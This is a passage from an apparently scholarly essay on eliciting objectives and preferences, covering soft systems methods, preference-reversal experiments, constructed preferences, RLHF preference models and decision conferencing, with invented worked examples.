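5. They look for changes that make sense in light of the models and that people with different views can live with.

Pidd explains the six parts of a root definition, which most users remember by the acronym CATWOE: customers (who may be victims as well as beneficiaries), actors, the transformation the system performs, the worldview that gives it meaning (*Weltanschauung* in German), the owners who could close it down, and the environment that constrains it. A root definition is a thinking tool, and its users don't have to believe that the system it describes exists.

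The Open University course suggests viewing a child support agency, which collects money from absent parents, either as a system to reduce the social security budget or as a system to secure the best future for children in lone-parent families. The details below are invented.

| | Budget definition | Children's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiaries | Taxpayers | Children |
| Transformation | Unpaid support becomes savings on benefits | Unpaid support becomes income for the child's household |
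| Worldview | Parents should pay for their children before taxpayers do | Children should not be poorer because their parents live apart |
| Measure of success | Benefit spending saved | Extra money reaching children's households |

Suppose two fathers could each pay £40 a week, but the agency has time to trace only one. The first child's mother lives on benefits, which fall by a pound for every pound of support she receives. The second child's mother receives no benefits. Tracing the first father saves taxpayers £40 a week but leaves his child's household no better off, while tracing the second gives his child's household the £40 and saves taxpayers nothing. Ranking the cases by taxpayer savings therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by household income, and better data about either family would not change that.

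Both activity models include tracing fathers, assessing what they can afford and collecting the money, but only the children's model includes finding out how the children are living. When the participants compare that model with the agency's practice, they may discover that nobody does this.

They can then look for changes. Both sides might support faster tracing, for different reasons. They might also agree that a mother on benefits may keep £10 of each £40, leaving £30 for taxpayers. No weighted sum of the two measures would single out this compromise. If a pound for the child's household counts for more than a pound of savings, the sum is highest when the mother keeps all £40. If it counts for less, the sum is highest when she keeps nothing, and if the two count equally, every division scores the same. An analyst could draw a curved utility function that peaks at £10, but might have no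 reason to choose that curve before the two sides had agreed on that figure.

Pidd applied the method to the Operational Research Society and gave five definitions of it. In one, the society was a provider of services, which would judge its success by the number and satisfaction of its members. In another, it was a band of evangelists whose purpose was to spread operations research to other organizations. He thought the society might need to be all five, with the emphasis changing over time.

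### Maps of ideas and linked decisions

In Colin Eden's cognitive mapping, an analyst interviews each participant and maps that person's ideas, with arrows from actions to their expected consequences and from those to goals. The group then works on a merged map. In the hospital case, the treasurer might draw an arrow from "build on the ring road" to "less debt", and a doctor might draw one from the same action to "no money for clinics". Each would see on the merged map the consequence that the other expected.

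In John Friend's strategic choice approach, which grew out of a study of city government in Coventry, participants begin by listing the decisions they face. They mark which ones affect each other and rule out incompatible combinations. The county might link the choice of site to decisions about bus routes and the closure of old clinics. The group then decides what to commit to now and what to leave open.

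Friend distinguished uncertainty about the outside world, about related decisions and about the values that should guide the choice. Planners can reduce uncertainty about the world through research, and uncertainty about related decisions by talking with the other decision makers. For uncertainty about values, they may need guidance from politicians or the public. Friend treated uncertainty about the objective as a separate category, but without the probabilities that Cyert and DeGroot used to calculate the value of resolving it.

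Jonathan Rosenhead, another British advocate, summarized the common ground in 1989. In the Open University course's version of his list, conventional operations research reduces everything to a common scale, trades one aim against another and assumes a single decision maker. The alternative is to look for options acceptable on each dimension, without trade-offs, and to postpone some decisions. Simon had suggested the same test in 1955 for a person choosing a job, and Rosenhead extended it to groups.

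### Evidence that the methods work

The evidence for soft methods is thin. In 2000 Pidd, a sympathetic insider, could cite only "informal reports" that academics and practitioners had taken them up, and he heard little of Ackoff's interactive planning. The use of soft methods is also weak evidence that they help, because managers may like a workshop that leads to a poor decision.

Ackoff advised the brewer Anheuser-Busch for more than 30 years, while its share of American beer sales rose from 7 to 41 percent. Ramage and Shipp quote a 1990 assessment that his contribution to this growth was real and considerable, although nobody could trace the growth to precise causes. Much of his work for the company concerned ordinary business matters such as logistics and marketing, so even proof that he contributed to the growth would not show that his approach to messes was responsible.

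There is better evidence that conventional methods left managers dissatisfied. The Open University course mentions surveys that found low satisfaction with operations research projects when Rosenhead proposed his alternatives. In an inquiry the Operational Research Society began in 1983, practitioners said they made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques and needed political skills to get things done. These findings explain the demand for alternatives, but they do not show that soft methods produce better decisions.

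A fair test is difficult because an organization deals with each mess only once, and the participants may disagree about what counts as success. The budget officials and the children's advocates could judge the £10 compromise differently ten years later. Researchers could still give the same dispute to similar groups, some with a facilitator and some without, and compare how many options the groups consider, how well they understand their opponents and whether they keep their agreements.

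### Power and missing numbers

Critics object that a facilitated discussion can hide differences in power. Churchman had raised the problem in 1967, when he listed trying to create "an aura of good feeling or consensus" as one way of taming a wicked problem. A mother who depends on benefits may hesitate to contradict the officials who pay them. A root definition names the owner who could close the agency, but it does not give the mother any of his power. Vidal, in *Operational research*, therefore distinguishes a "critical" school from hard and soft operations research, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

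Optimization can also hide power. Pidd notes that analysts who present their answer as the only rational one can dismiss anyone who disagrees as irrational. He asks who benefits from a proposed improvement, since a decision that raises a company's value may put many people out of work. Still, outsiders can find and challenge the weights in a published formula, whereas a workshop may leave no record of whose view prevailed or why.

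Another objection is that soft methods compute nothing. The child-support agency cannot use two root definitions to work out how many caseworkers to hire or how much a new benefit rule will cost. Analysts have responded by combining methods. They use discussion to decide what to model, calculate the effects, and take the results back to the participants. From the 1980s, facilitators also built decision models with the people who had to make the decision.

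Public disputes sometimes led modelers to broaden their work. *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis* (Majone, 1981) describes the energy models of the early 1970s, which dealt mainly with technical and economic matters such as fuel supply, demand and prices. They left out safety, nuclear proliferation and the political effects of relying on large power plants. As opinion polarized, modelers generally accepted that they had to cover these subjects too. A larger model could show more of the disputed consequences, but people still had to decide how much each one mattered.

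### No single objective to learn

Majone's table comparing the stages of applied analysis lists goals as "given" in the operations research of the 1940s and the systems analysis of the 1950s, and as "ill-defined" in the policy analysis of the 1960s and 1970s. The first two entries support Russell's account of these fields, although Hitch complained at RAND in the 1950s that analysts chose their criteria too casually. The third describes a branch of the same tradition that no longer took the objective as given.

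Proponents of soft operations research accept that individuals want things and that facts can change their minds, but they deny that every dispute conceals one objective that an analyst could learn by asking enough questions. Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility assumes such an objective. In the child-support case, an analyst could know exactly what every official, mother and father prefers and still not know which measure of success to use.

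According to Rittel and Webber, the parties to a planning dispute disagree partly about how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. A utilitarian proposal to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare would not settle that disagreement, because measuring the sum requires such comparisons. This does not prove that no correct answer exists, since some of the parties may be right. But the planner still has a problem if they share no method for finding the answer.

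The same difficulty arises in Russell's assistance games when they involve more than one person. A machine that observed all the parties to the child-support dispute would learn more about each of them, but its designers would still have to choose a rule for combining the parties' preferences.

If nobody can show that a decision is correct, the way people reach it matters more. Majone quotes the policy scholar Harvey Brooks, who compared analysis to a court, where the losing side accepts a judgment largely because both sides accepted the rules and the procedure before they knew the outcome. Soft methods can earn similar acceptance, but only from people who had a say in the procedure. The absent fathers in the child-support case may never have been invited to take part.

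## Preferences made in the asking, 1971 to 2026

Soft operations research dealt with people who want different things. A single person can pose a similar difficulty if what she seems to want depends on how she is asked. The standard gamble, the multi-attribute interview and adaptive utility all assume that two sound ways of asking will produce the same ranking of the options. Psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance. Where it fails, an analyst cannot tell which ranking, if either, is the person's own.

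### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, tested the assumption in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They used pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a riskier one with a bigger prize. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

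In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. A student who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they asked more for the riskier one.

A second experiment asked for buying prices, which people tend to set lower. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They answered every question three times, heard their earlier answers, and could change them.

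| Participants | Chose safer bet: share who priced riskier bet higher | Chose riskier bet: share who priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone would produce both kinds of reversal equally often if people were equally careless in choosing and in pricing. It could produce a lopsided pattern if they were more careless in one task, so Lichtenstein and Slovic allowed for that. They supposed that a share *p* of true preferences favored the safer bet, and that students misreported their preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. It follows that

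*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

Here *a* is the share of answers that favored the safer bet both times, *d* is the share that favored the riskier bet both times, and *b* and *c* are the shares of the two kinds of reversal. In the first experiment *a* was 0.085, *b* 0.425, *c* 0.031 and *d* 0.459, so the right-hand side is 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. A more flexible model might fit, such as one in which pricing errors usually favor big prizes, but those errors would no longer be random.

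The experimenters then interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals, showing the more stubborn ones how the reversals could lose them money. If a student prefers the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $7, a dealer can sell him the riskier bet for $7, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4. The dealer then holds both bets again, plus $3, and can repeat the process. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt. One student said he had used "two different models" and saw no need to change them.

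### Attempts to make the effect disappear

Students in a laboratory may not try very hard. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment that a professional dealer ran with a roulette wheel on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino. Seven of the 44 people who finished a game worked as dealers in the city. When players chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 81 percent of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher 10 percent of the time.

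The casino also offered bets that lost money on average, to test whether players just liked to set high prices. High prices on these bets would have worked against the predicted effect, but players still reversed in 76 percent of the relevant cases. This figure is less reliable because the analysis left out about a third of the responses to losing bets, mostly pairs in which a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. Most games also used five-cent chips, so the stakes were modest.

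The result was a bigger problem for economists, whose reaction the psychologist Paul Slovic describes in a review of the research (Slovic 1995, *The Construction of Preference*). In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the possibility that participants had behaved oddly because psychologists ran the earlier studies. They offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for question order, and had economists run the sessions, but participants still reversed their preferences. Grether and Plott wrote that the inconsistency suggested that no "optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even the simplest choices.

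Other economists raised the payoffs or put the money on a desk in front of the participant. With the money on the desk, reversals became somewhat less common but did not go away.

### How the question changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Some participants set prices by multiplying the prize by the chance of winning it and forgot about the possible loss. For the pair above, this rule gives $3.96 for the safer bet and $5.28 for the riskier one. In the first experiment, the students' prices for riskier bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while their prices for safer bets averaged 7 cents too low.

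The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this account. When the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, students chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the safer bet had the larger loss. The size of the losses did not affect which bet they priced higher. The size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), tested two explanations for why a person might choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. She might have circular preferences, like the pizza eater Russell imagined, or she might price bets in a way that does not match her choices. To tell which, they asked her to choose between each bet and a sum of cash between her two prices. If she priced the riskier bet at $7 but chose $5 in cash over it, she had overpriced it. Circular preferences accounted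 for 10 percent of the reversals, and overpricing of the riskier bet for nearly two-thirds.

They explained the overpricing by compatibility, meaning that a prize in dollars counts for more when the answer also has to be in dollars. If so, replacing the cash prizes with things like restaurant dinners and movie passes should make reversals rarer, and in a related study it cut them from 41 to 24 percent. Reversals also occur without risk. When participants chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 percent took the earlier payment, but 75 percent put the higher figure on the later one when asked what immediate sum each was worth.

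Another experiment is closer to the hospital planners' problem. Slovic describes two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between the programs, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the program that saved more lives. The most important attribute, in this case casualties, seems to count for more when people choose between options than when they fill in a missing number. An analyst who asks the hospital chair to choose between two sites may therefore infer a much higher value for a minute than one who asks her what cost would make the sites equally attractive.

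### Noise, method and missing preferences

These experiments can suggest that answers about preferences are noisy, that they depend on the method of asking, or that there was no preference before someone asked. An analyst can deal with random noise by asking more questions and averaging the answers. If the method biases the answers, repeating it only makes the analyst more confident of a biased figure. If there was no preference before the question, no method can recover one.

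The data show that noise alone cannot explain the answers and that the method of asking clearly matters. They do not by themselves show that preferences were missing. A student may have had a settled preference for the safer bet and been bad at expressing it as a price, just as someone can know which of two suitcases is heavier and misjudge their weight in pounds. Tversky and colleagues were careful to say that calling a price too high did not commit them to treating the choice as the true preference.

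*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1979 study that gives better evidence for missing preferences. People judged how many times better or worse for society a death from a given cause was than a standard loss, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups gave nearly the same multipliers, with a correlation of 0.94 across 34 causes of death. The average for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the $1 million group and 0.89 in the $10,000 group, which implies a cost of $910,000 or $8,900.

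People therefore had fairly stable views about which deaths were worse, but apparently no dollar figure for any of them. They may have ignored the standard, and Gregory and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. Still, the study shows that one part of a preference can exist without another. Gregory and colleagues expect prices to reflect people's values well for groceries, less well for cars and houses, and hardly at all for clean air or endangered species, which nobody has bought.

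Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences while answering, at least about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options such as careers and surgery. He borrowed a joke about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." His colleague Baruch Fischhoff had argued in 1991 that people often lack ready-made values. Fischhoff (2005) takes an intermediate position, that people work out an answer to a specific question from more general, basic values. On that view, the hospital chair may sincerely value prompt treatment and careful spending but have no price for a minute until an analyst asks for one.

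### Preferences found through practice

Plott defended a different view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have stable preferences but may need practice, feedback and incentives before they act on them. He had already conceded that the theory of rational choice fails when researchers test it directly, but in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986) he kept it because no alternative achieved as much. It helped to explain bidding and speculation, for example, and to design new institutions.

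The best evidence that preferences are discovered rather than constructed comes from experimental markets, in which people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic, who favored the constructive view, reports that two sets of such experiments finally eliminated preference reversals. One set is in Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less frequent.

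Even eliminating preference reversals completely would not show that people had discovered preferences they already had. A trader who keeps losing money can become consistent by lowering her price for the riskier bet or by choosing that bet more often, and either change ends the losses. A stronger test would be to give similar people different kinds of practice and compare the preferences they end up with. Matching preferences would suggest discovery, while preferences that depended on the training would suggest construction.

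The answer may also vary from case to case. Someone who tastes tripe for the first time probably discovers a preference she already had. But a county builds one hospital in a generation, and the chair faces no market penalty for inconsistent answers about it. Even if she has a stable preference in Plott's sense, she may never get the practice needed to discover it.

### Standards for building a preference

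In the early 1990s the argument had consequences for polluters, because American courts and agencies needed dollar figures for damage to rivers, wildlife and other things without a market price. Economists got many of these figures from contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement. A federal court had recently given such surveys the same standing as evidence from actual behavior.

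Gregory and colleagues thought the surveys created much of the value they claimed to measure. In one study, Toronto residents would pay almost as much to protect fishing in a small area of Ontario as in the whole province. Gregory and colleagues wanted to keep asking people about environmental damage, but to have the designers of surveys work as architects rather than archaeologists, "to build a defensible expression of value". Since they did not believe that a true dollar value existed, they could not judge a survey by how close it came to one. They judged the process instead and proposed that a good method should:

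- cover the several things people value about a place, such as its beauty, wildlife and jobs
- avoid questions that many people will refuse to answer
- leave out considerations that are legally irrelevant, such as dislike of the company responsible
- get facts from experts and values from the public
- ask the question that the decision requires.

In pollution cases, the last standard rules out the usual question of what people would pay to undo the damage. If a factory poisons a lake, the legal issue is how much the damage matters to the neighbors. Many people also refuse to name a sum because they think the polluter should pay. In one study of air quality, 35 percent of respondents refused or said zero, although their other answers showed that they valued the improvement highly.

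Gregory and colleagues proposed multi-attribute interviews with three to ten groups of affected people, each with three to seven members. The groups would choose and weight the attributes themselves, and the analyst would convert the total score into dollars. Suppose, with invented figures, a spill scores 400 points of damage in total. If 2 of those points represent lost fish that would have sold for $3,000, a point is worth $1,500 and the whole spill $600,000. One conversion is enough in theory, but they advised finding several. If lost house sales implied only $500 a point, the analyst would know to recheck some of the scores.

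John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade extended the idea in 1999 with what they called a building code for measuring preferences. They listed common faults in how people construct preferences and ways to reduce them. They also distinguished between measuring preferences to design a policy and measuring them to predict behavior. For example, a pollster forecasting a referendum should not help voters think harder than they will in the voting booth.

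Two analysts could meet all five standards and still produce different values for the same lake. Gregory and colleagues expected the groups to disagree about the total, and suggested checking whether small changes to their answers would bring them closer. Their interviews also rely on people matching one attribute against another, a task in which few people's answers favored the safer highway program.

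The person asking also gains some power over the answer. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who explain the options and leave the decision to the patient cannot claim merely to respect an existing preference if their explanation helps to form it. MacLean wanted doctors to accept this role knowingly and to avoid dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules for doing so.

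### Training the people who train the machine

AI developers now collect preferences on a very large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward function to people's comparisons, much as control engineers fit cost weights to an expert's comparisons, and then train an AI system to earn a high reward. The fitting requires a model of how people turn what they value into an answer, so it can run into the same problem as the bets.

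Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), studied this with a driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short stretches of driving. Under the partial return model, which most researchers use, people prefer the stretch that earned more points, while under the regret model they prefer the one with the better decisions.

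The partial return and regret models can make very different predictions. In an invented example, two drivers start six moves from their destination. The first makes three moves toward it and scores −3. The second makes three moves in the opposite direction, picks up a coin and scores −2. Partial return favors the second driver by 1 point, and the standard formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent, that a person will prefer the second driver's stretch. But the first driver can still finish with 44 points and the second with only 39, so the regret model gives that same preference a probability of less than 1 percent. Two people who value points, coins and the destination identically could give opposite answers, and a program that assumed the wrong model for one of them would infer that person's values incorrectly.

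The researchers tried to change the answers to fit the program. When they showed people the relevant totals for each stretch, or trained them to judge by one of the two models, the answers conformed closely to the model the researchers had chosen. But in a follow-up in a new setting, people trained in one of the models did not conform to it, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted the answers, though the effect was statistically significant only for some models and settings.

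These results are strong evidence that answers depend on the method. They cannot show whether people lack a prior preference, because the researchers held the reward fixed and tried only to change how people expressed it. In Gregory and colleagues' approach, a survey architect helps people work out a view they can defend, whereas this training makes people's answers easier for an algorithm to interpret. That is useful if people already know what they value, but otherwise the training could produce clean, consistent data about a preference that the interface helped to create.

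### Uncertainty about whether there is a utility function

In an assistance game, the machine assigns a probability to each candidate for the person's utility function, and the probabilities add up to 1:

P(*u*₁) + P(*u*₂) + … + P(*uₙ*) = 1.

If the machine assigns all its probability to a list of candidate utility functions, it leaves none for the possibility that the person has no utility function. New evidence can shift probability among the candidates, but it cannot lower their total.

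Suppose the hospital chair's choices between sites always imply that a minute is worth $24 million, and her answers to matching questions always imply $4 million. A machine that asks only matching questions will become almost certain of $4 million and recommend the valley, while one that offers only choices will become almost certain of $24 million and recommend the town center. Each would calculate less and less value in asking her anything else. The designers could add the effect of the question to the model so that the machine predicts both kinds of answer correctly, but they would still have to decide which kind, if either, it should act on.

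Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a philosophical version of this objection. He argues that assuming a utility function already commits one to a view of what human values are like, even though it is presented as a modeling choice. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so when they conflict "there is no right weighting to know". He thinks keeping a set of Pareto efficient options does not solve the problem, because the machine must eventually pick one. It then has to use some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

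Spizzirri treats Berlin's position as established, but philosophers dispute it. The experiments on preference reversal do not prove it either, because people might misjudge trade-offs between values that are comparable. The experiments do support a more modest doubt. In a 1991 passage that Slovic quotes, the psychologist David Krantz suggested that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized", and that people act as problem solvers with many goals they cannot reduce to one. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and people to monitor it. He directs his criticism at autonomous systems that change the world their objective was specified for.

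Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw directly on Slovic and Lichtenstein. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. All of these change over time, and asking about them can change them. An AI system that talks to someone every day therefore helps to form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate this influence so that people's values develop coherently, from good information and without manipulation, and are values people approve of on reflection.

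Their standards resemble those of Gregory and colleagues but are harder to apply. A survey about a lake ends, and other people can inspect its questions afterward, whereas a daily companion's influence has no obvious end and may extend to the judgment by which a person would approve or reject it. If she says after five years that she is happy with what she has come to want, the system has partly produced her approval.

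## Working out objectives with the people who decide, 1982 to 2015

Gregory and colleagues wanted analysts to help people build their preferences carefully. Some decision analysts had been doing something similar with company boards and government committees since the early 1980s. Like the users of soft systems methodology, these analysts expected people to find out what they wanted partly by arguing over a model. But their models used the probabilities, weights and utilities of ordinary decision analysis, so the analysts could also calculate each option's value.

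Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics developed one of these methods. His *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025) looks back on more than 50 years of such work. He writes that clients come to an analyst because they feel uneasy, and that their preferences turn out to be "ill formed or absent". The analyst therefore does not optimize anything or tell them the right answer. *A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984) calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. In practice, the analyst and the clients keep revising the model until it gives them no new intuitions.

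### A board that refused eleven times

Phillips first described the idea in a case study, *Requisite decision modelling* (1982). A British manufacturer earned 70 percent of its revenue from a product that had nearly killed a user. The managing director feared a government ban and wanted to sell a safer design, but customers might soon leave that design too for microchip technology. The board had turned him down 11 times in 11 months.

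Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each uncertain event. When the managing director saw it, he remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so they added a branch for a troubled launch. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new design and 30 for the old one.

Averaged over these paths, the new design was worth £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. A clear launch, which had a probability of 0.6, was worth £88.8 million. The value of a troubled launch, *t*, follows from

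0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4*t* = 81.6,

so *t* is £70.8 million, which is less than the old design was worth.

The managing director asked if he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the difference between 88.8 and 77.2, to ensure a clear launch. Phillips said yes. But after spending that much, the company would do no better with the new design than with the old one, and it could expect £81.6 million by launching without extra spending. A guarantee was therefore worth at most £7.2 million, the difference between 88.8 and 81.6. The managing director thought he could come close to a guarantee for less than half of the £11.6 million. Spending the full half, £5.8 million, would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a clear launch above 92 percent.

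At the next board meeting, three directors disputed some of the inputs. The old design came out ahead if the analyst made all three directors' changes, but the new one stayed ahead with any two. No director thought all three were right, so the board approved the new design without agreeing on the figures.

This reasoning can fail if each director knows most about the figure he disputes. One may doubt the sales forecast, another the launch and another the costs. If each is right about his own subject and wrong to dismiss his colleagues' doubts, the board should change all three figures and keep the old design, although none of the directors believes it should.

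The directors also argued about probabilities and money, so the case shows how a group can agree despite uncertainty about the world. Phillips's later cases are better evidence about objectives.

### Two or three days in a room

Most of those cases used a decision conference. Cameron Peterson, an analyst at a consulting firm near Washington, came upon the format in the late 1970s. The head of Westinghouse's elevator division brought his whole team of about 20 managers to a workshop, when Peterson had expected him to bring only a few colleagues. Phillips's group in London adopted the format in 1981.

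A decision conference brings together people who have a stake in the decision and know the problem. Phillips (1991), in *Decision conferencing*, explains that they talk as in an ordinary meeting and do not use computers themselves. An outside facilitator guides them through the stages but offers no opinions on the content. The group discusses the issues, and an analyst builds a first model during the meeting from the participants' scores, weights and probabilities. Participants do not have to agree with the model's results. According to *Decision conferencing* (2006), the gap between those results and their intuitions drives the discussion.

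A pharmaceutical company's managers ran into such a gap when they reviewed 12 drug projects. They had scored the options for each project on unmet medical need, financial value and future potential, and multiplied the result by the chance of regulatory approval. For the same budget as the current plan, the model recommended a set of options that left out five of those in the plan. This surprised the managers. They tried counting only financial value, and found that the company would neglect too many drugs that patients needed. If they counted only medical need, the company would miss too many chances to make money. Counting only future potential might have endangered the current share price. They went back to a balance of the three and adjusted it for practical constraints.

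These managers had supplied weights before they knew what the weights implied, and they judged the weights by the results. Control engineers had done the same with cost weights. Phillips reports that the better plan was worth $1.37 billion more than the current one, but this figure comes from the managers' own estimates, so it is not independent evidence that they chose well.

Revision can also show that a group has asked for the wrong kind of objective. Phillips once worked with medical experts who were comparing agents that improve magnetic resonance images. They agreed on the data but not on the weights for eight criteria, because the weights depended on the patient. At his suggestion they invented a typical patient and agreed on weights for that patient, then complained that the model would not apply to many real patients. They ended up with eight descriptions of patients, each with its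 own weights. Phillips blamed himself for bringing the idea of an average patient from his work with drug regulators.

The group stops when further changes bring no new intuitions. Phillips later added that another sign to stop is that the person responsible no longer feels uneasy. Robb Wilmot, the head of Britain's largest computer company, had £200 million to allocate to developing alternatives to mainframes. A few days after a decision conference, he sat with Phillips and tried out one assumption after another. Suddenly he told Phillips to close the computer because he now knew what to do, though Phillips never found out what he decided.

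Participants do not always have to agree on weights. In 2005 a British government committee compared six ways of storing radioactive waste and three ways of burying it deep underground, using 26 criteria. Experts scored the options, and groups of citizens, local governments, campaigners and others supplied the weights. Deep burial scored higher than storage with every group's weights. One member, a former chair of Greenpeace in Britain, had always said he would never allow it. He told Phillips he had changed his mind "because all the other options are worse!" The government accepted the recommendation in 2006, but 19 years later it had still not chosen a site. The committee had agreed on a method of disposal but had not decided whose district would receive the waste.

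### When the ideas stop coming

A group may stop having new intuitions because it understands its problem, or because it is tired and wants to stop. Phillips advises facilitators to set a stopping time and complete every stage by then, so the timetable partly determines when the thinking ends. Relief is not a reliable sign that the group understands its problem either, since people can feel relieved after a bad decision.

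An external threat may make a group stop looking for ideas too early. *Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support* (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1990) includes a summary of research on decision conferences. In a close study of 12 conferences, groups facing an external threat considered fewer options and fewer criteria than groups facing little threat. The researchers treated this result as a working hypothesis because the sample was small and came from a collection dominated by one computer company.

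An experiment with individuals raises a more serious doubt about whether people can list their own objectives when asked. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 295 business students to list their objectives in choosing an internship. They then asked some of the students to review their lists and add anything they had missed, and only 20 percent did. They told others that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at first and that most can think of more, and 88 percent of this group added at least one. The students in the first group had probably overlooked just as much, but a plain request to check again helped few of them find it.

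The students worked alone, whereas members of a decision conference can use a model and one another's views to prompt their thinking. Phillips also recommended safeguards, such as including people with different views, using disagreement and having a neutral specialist. These safeguards make premature agreement less likely but do not reveal it when it happens. It would be safer to treat a lack of new intuitions as a reason to challenge the group once more, perhaps by telling its members that groups usually miss something or by bringing in someone who was not there.

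### Asking why it matters

Ralph Keeney, who did much of the early work on multi-attribute utility, came to think that analysts gave too little attention to where objectives come from. In the preface to his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, he complained that books on decision making explain how to evaluate alternatives "given some quantitative objective function", but not how to work out the objectives behind it. His complaint supports Russell's description of normal practice, and came almost 40 years after Hitch's.

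In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney argues that people usually work backward, identifying alternatives first and then looking for criteria to judge them. He thinks they should start with what they care about. For example, people who drafted air pollution standards usually focused on parts per million of each pollutant. If they had asked the people affected, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

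Keeney's main technique is to take each objective on a list and ask, "Why is this objective important?" An objective that matters because it helps achieve something else is a means objective, and one that matters for its own sake in the decision at hand is a fundamental objective.

Suppose a road authority wants slower traffic. When asked why, its officials say that slower cars crash less often. When asked why that matters, they say that crashes kill people. They can afford one of three plans. The average speed in town is now 30 miles per hour, and the district has 1,000 crashes and 20 deaths a year (all figures are invented).

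| Plan | Average speed in town (mph) | Crashes a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limits in town | 25 | 900 | 18 |
| Redesigned parking lots | 30 | 700 | 20 |
| Barriers down the middle of highways | 30 | 1,050 | 12 |

Officials who wanted to minimize speed would choose the lower limits, and those who wanted to minimize crashes would choose the parking lots, which save no lives. The barriers cause more crashes, because cars hit them, but they prevent the head-on collisions that kill people. Officials who saw their task as slowing traffic might never have considered barriers.

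Adding the objectives together does not help. If the officials score each plan as crashes + 10 × deaths, with lower scores better, the parking lots get 900, the speed limits 1,080 and the barriers 1,170, so the plan that saves the most lives comes last. Bond and colleagues advise including only fundamental objectives in such a formula, because otherwise some consequences count twice. If the officials also care about injuries and repair bills, they should list those separately instead of using the number of crashes as a proxy.

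An objective can be fundamental in one decision and a means in another. A police officer responsible for one street can influence speeds there and not much else, so slower traffic is a sensible fundamental objective for her. A health minister may regard fewer road deaths as one means to longer lives, and might do more for the same money by opening heart clinics. In Keeney's own example, an environmental agency could try to reduce emissions of carbon monoxide, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it or its effects on their health. Each of these aims is broader than the one before and calls for considering a wider range of actions.

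RAND's analysts had also noticed that the same thing can be a means for one person and an objective for another. Keeney added a practical rule for when to stop asking why an objective matters. A fundamental objective should be one that the available options affect, and the decision should include every way the person can influence it. Someone choosing dinner should not use quality of life as the objective, because most ways to improve it have nothing to do with dinner.

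Once the officials have settled on saving lives, they still need a way to measure it. Counting deaths treats the deaths of a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old as equally bad. In Keeney's example, the child loses 66 expected years of life and the older person 6, so counting lost years makes preventing the child's death eleven times as important.

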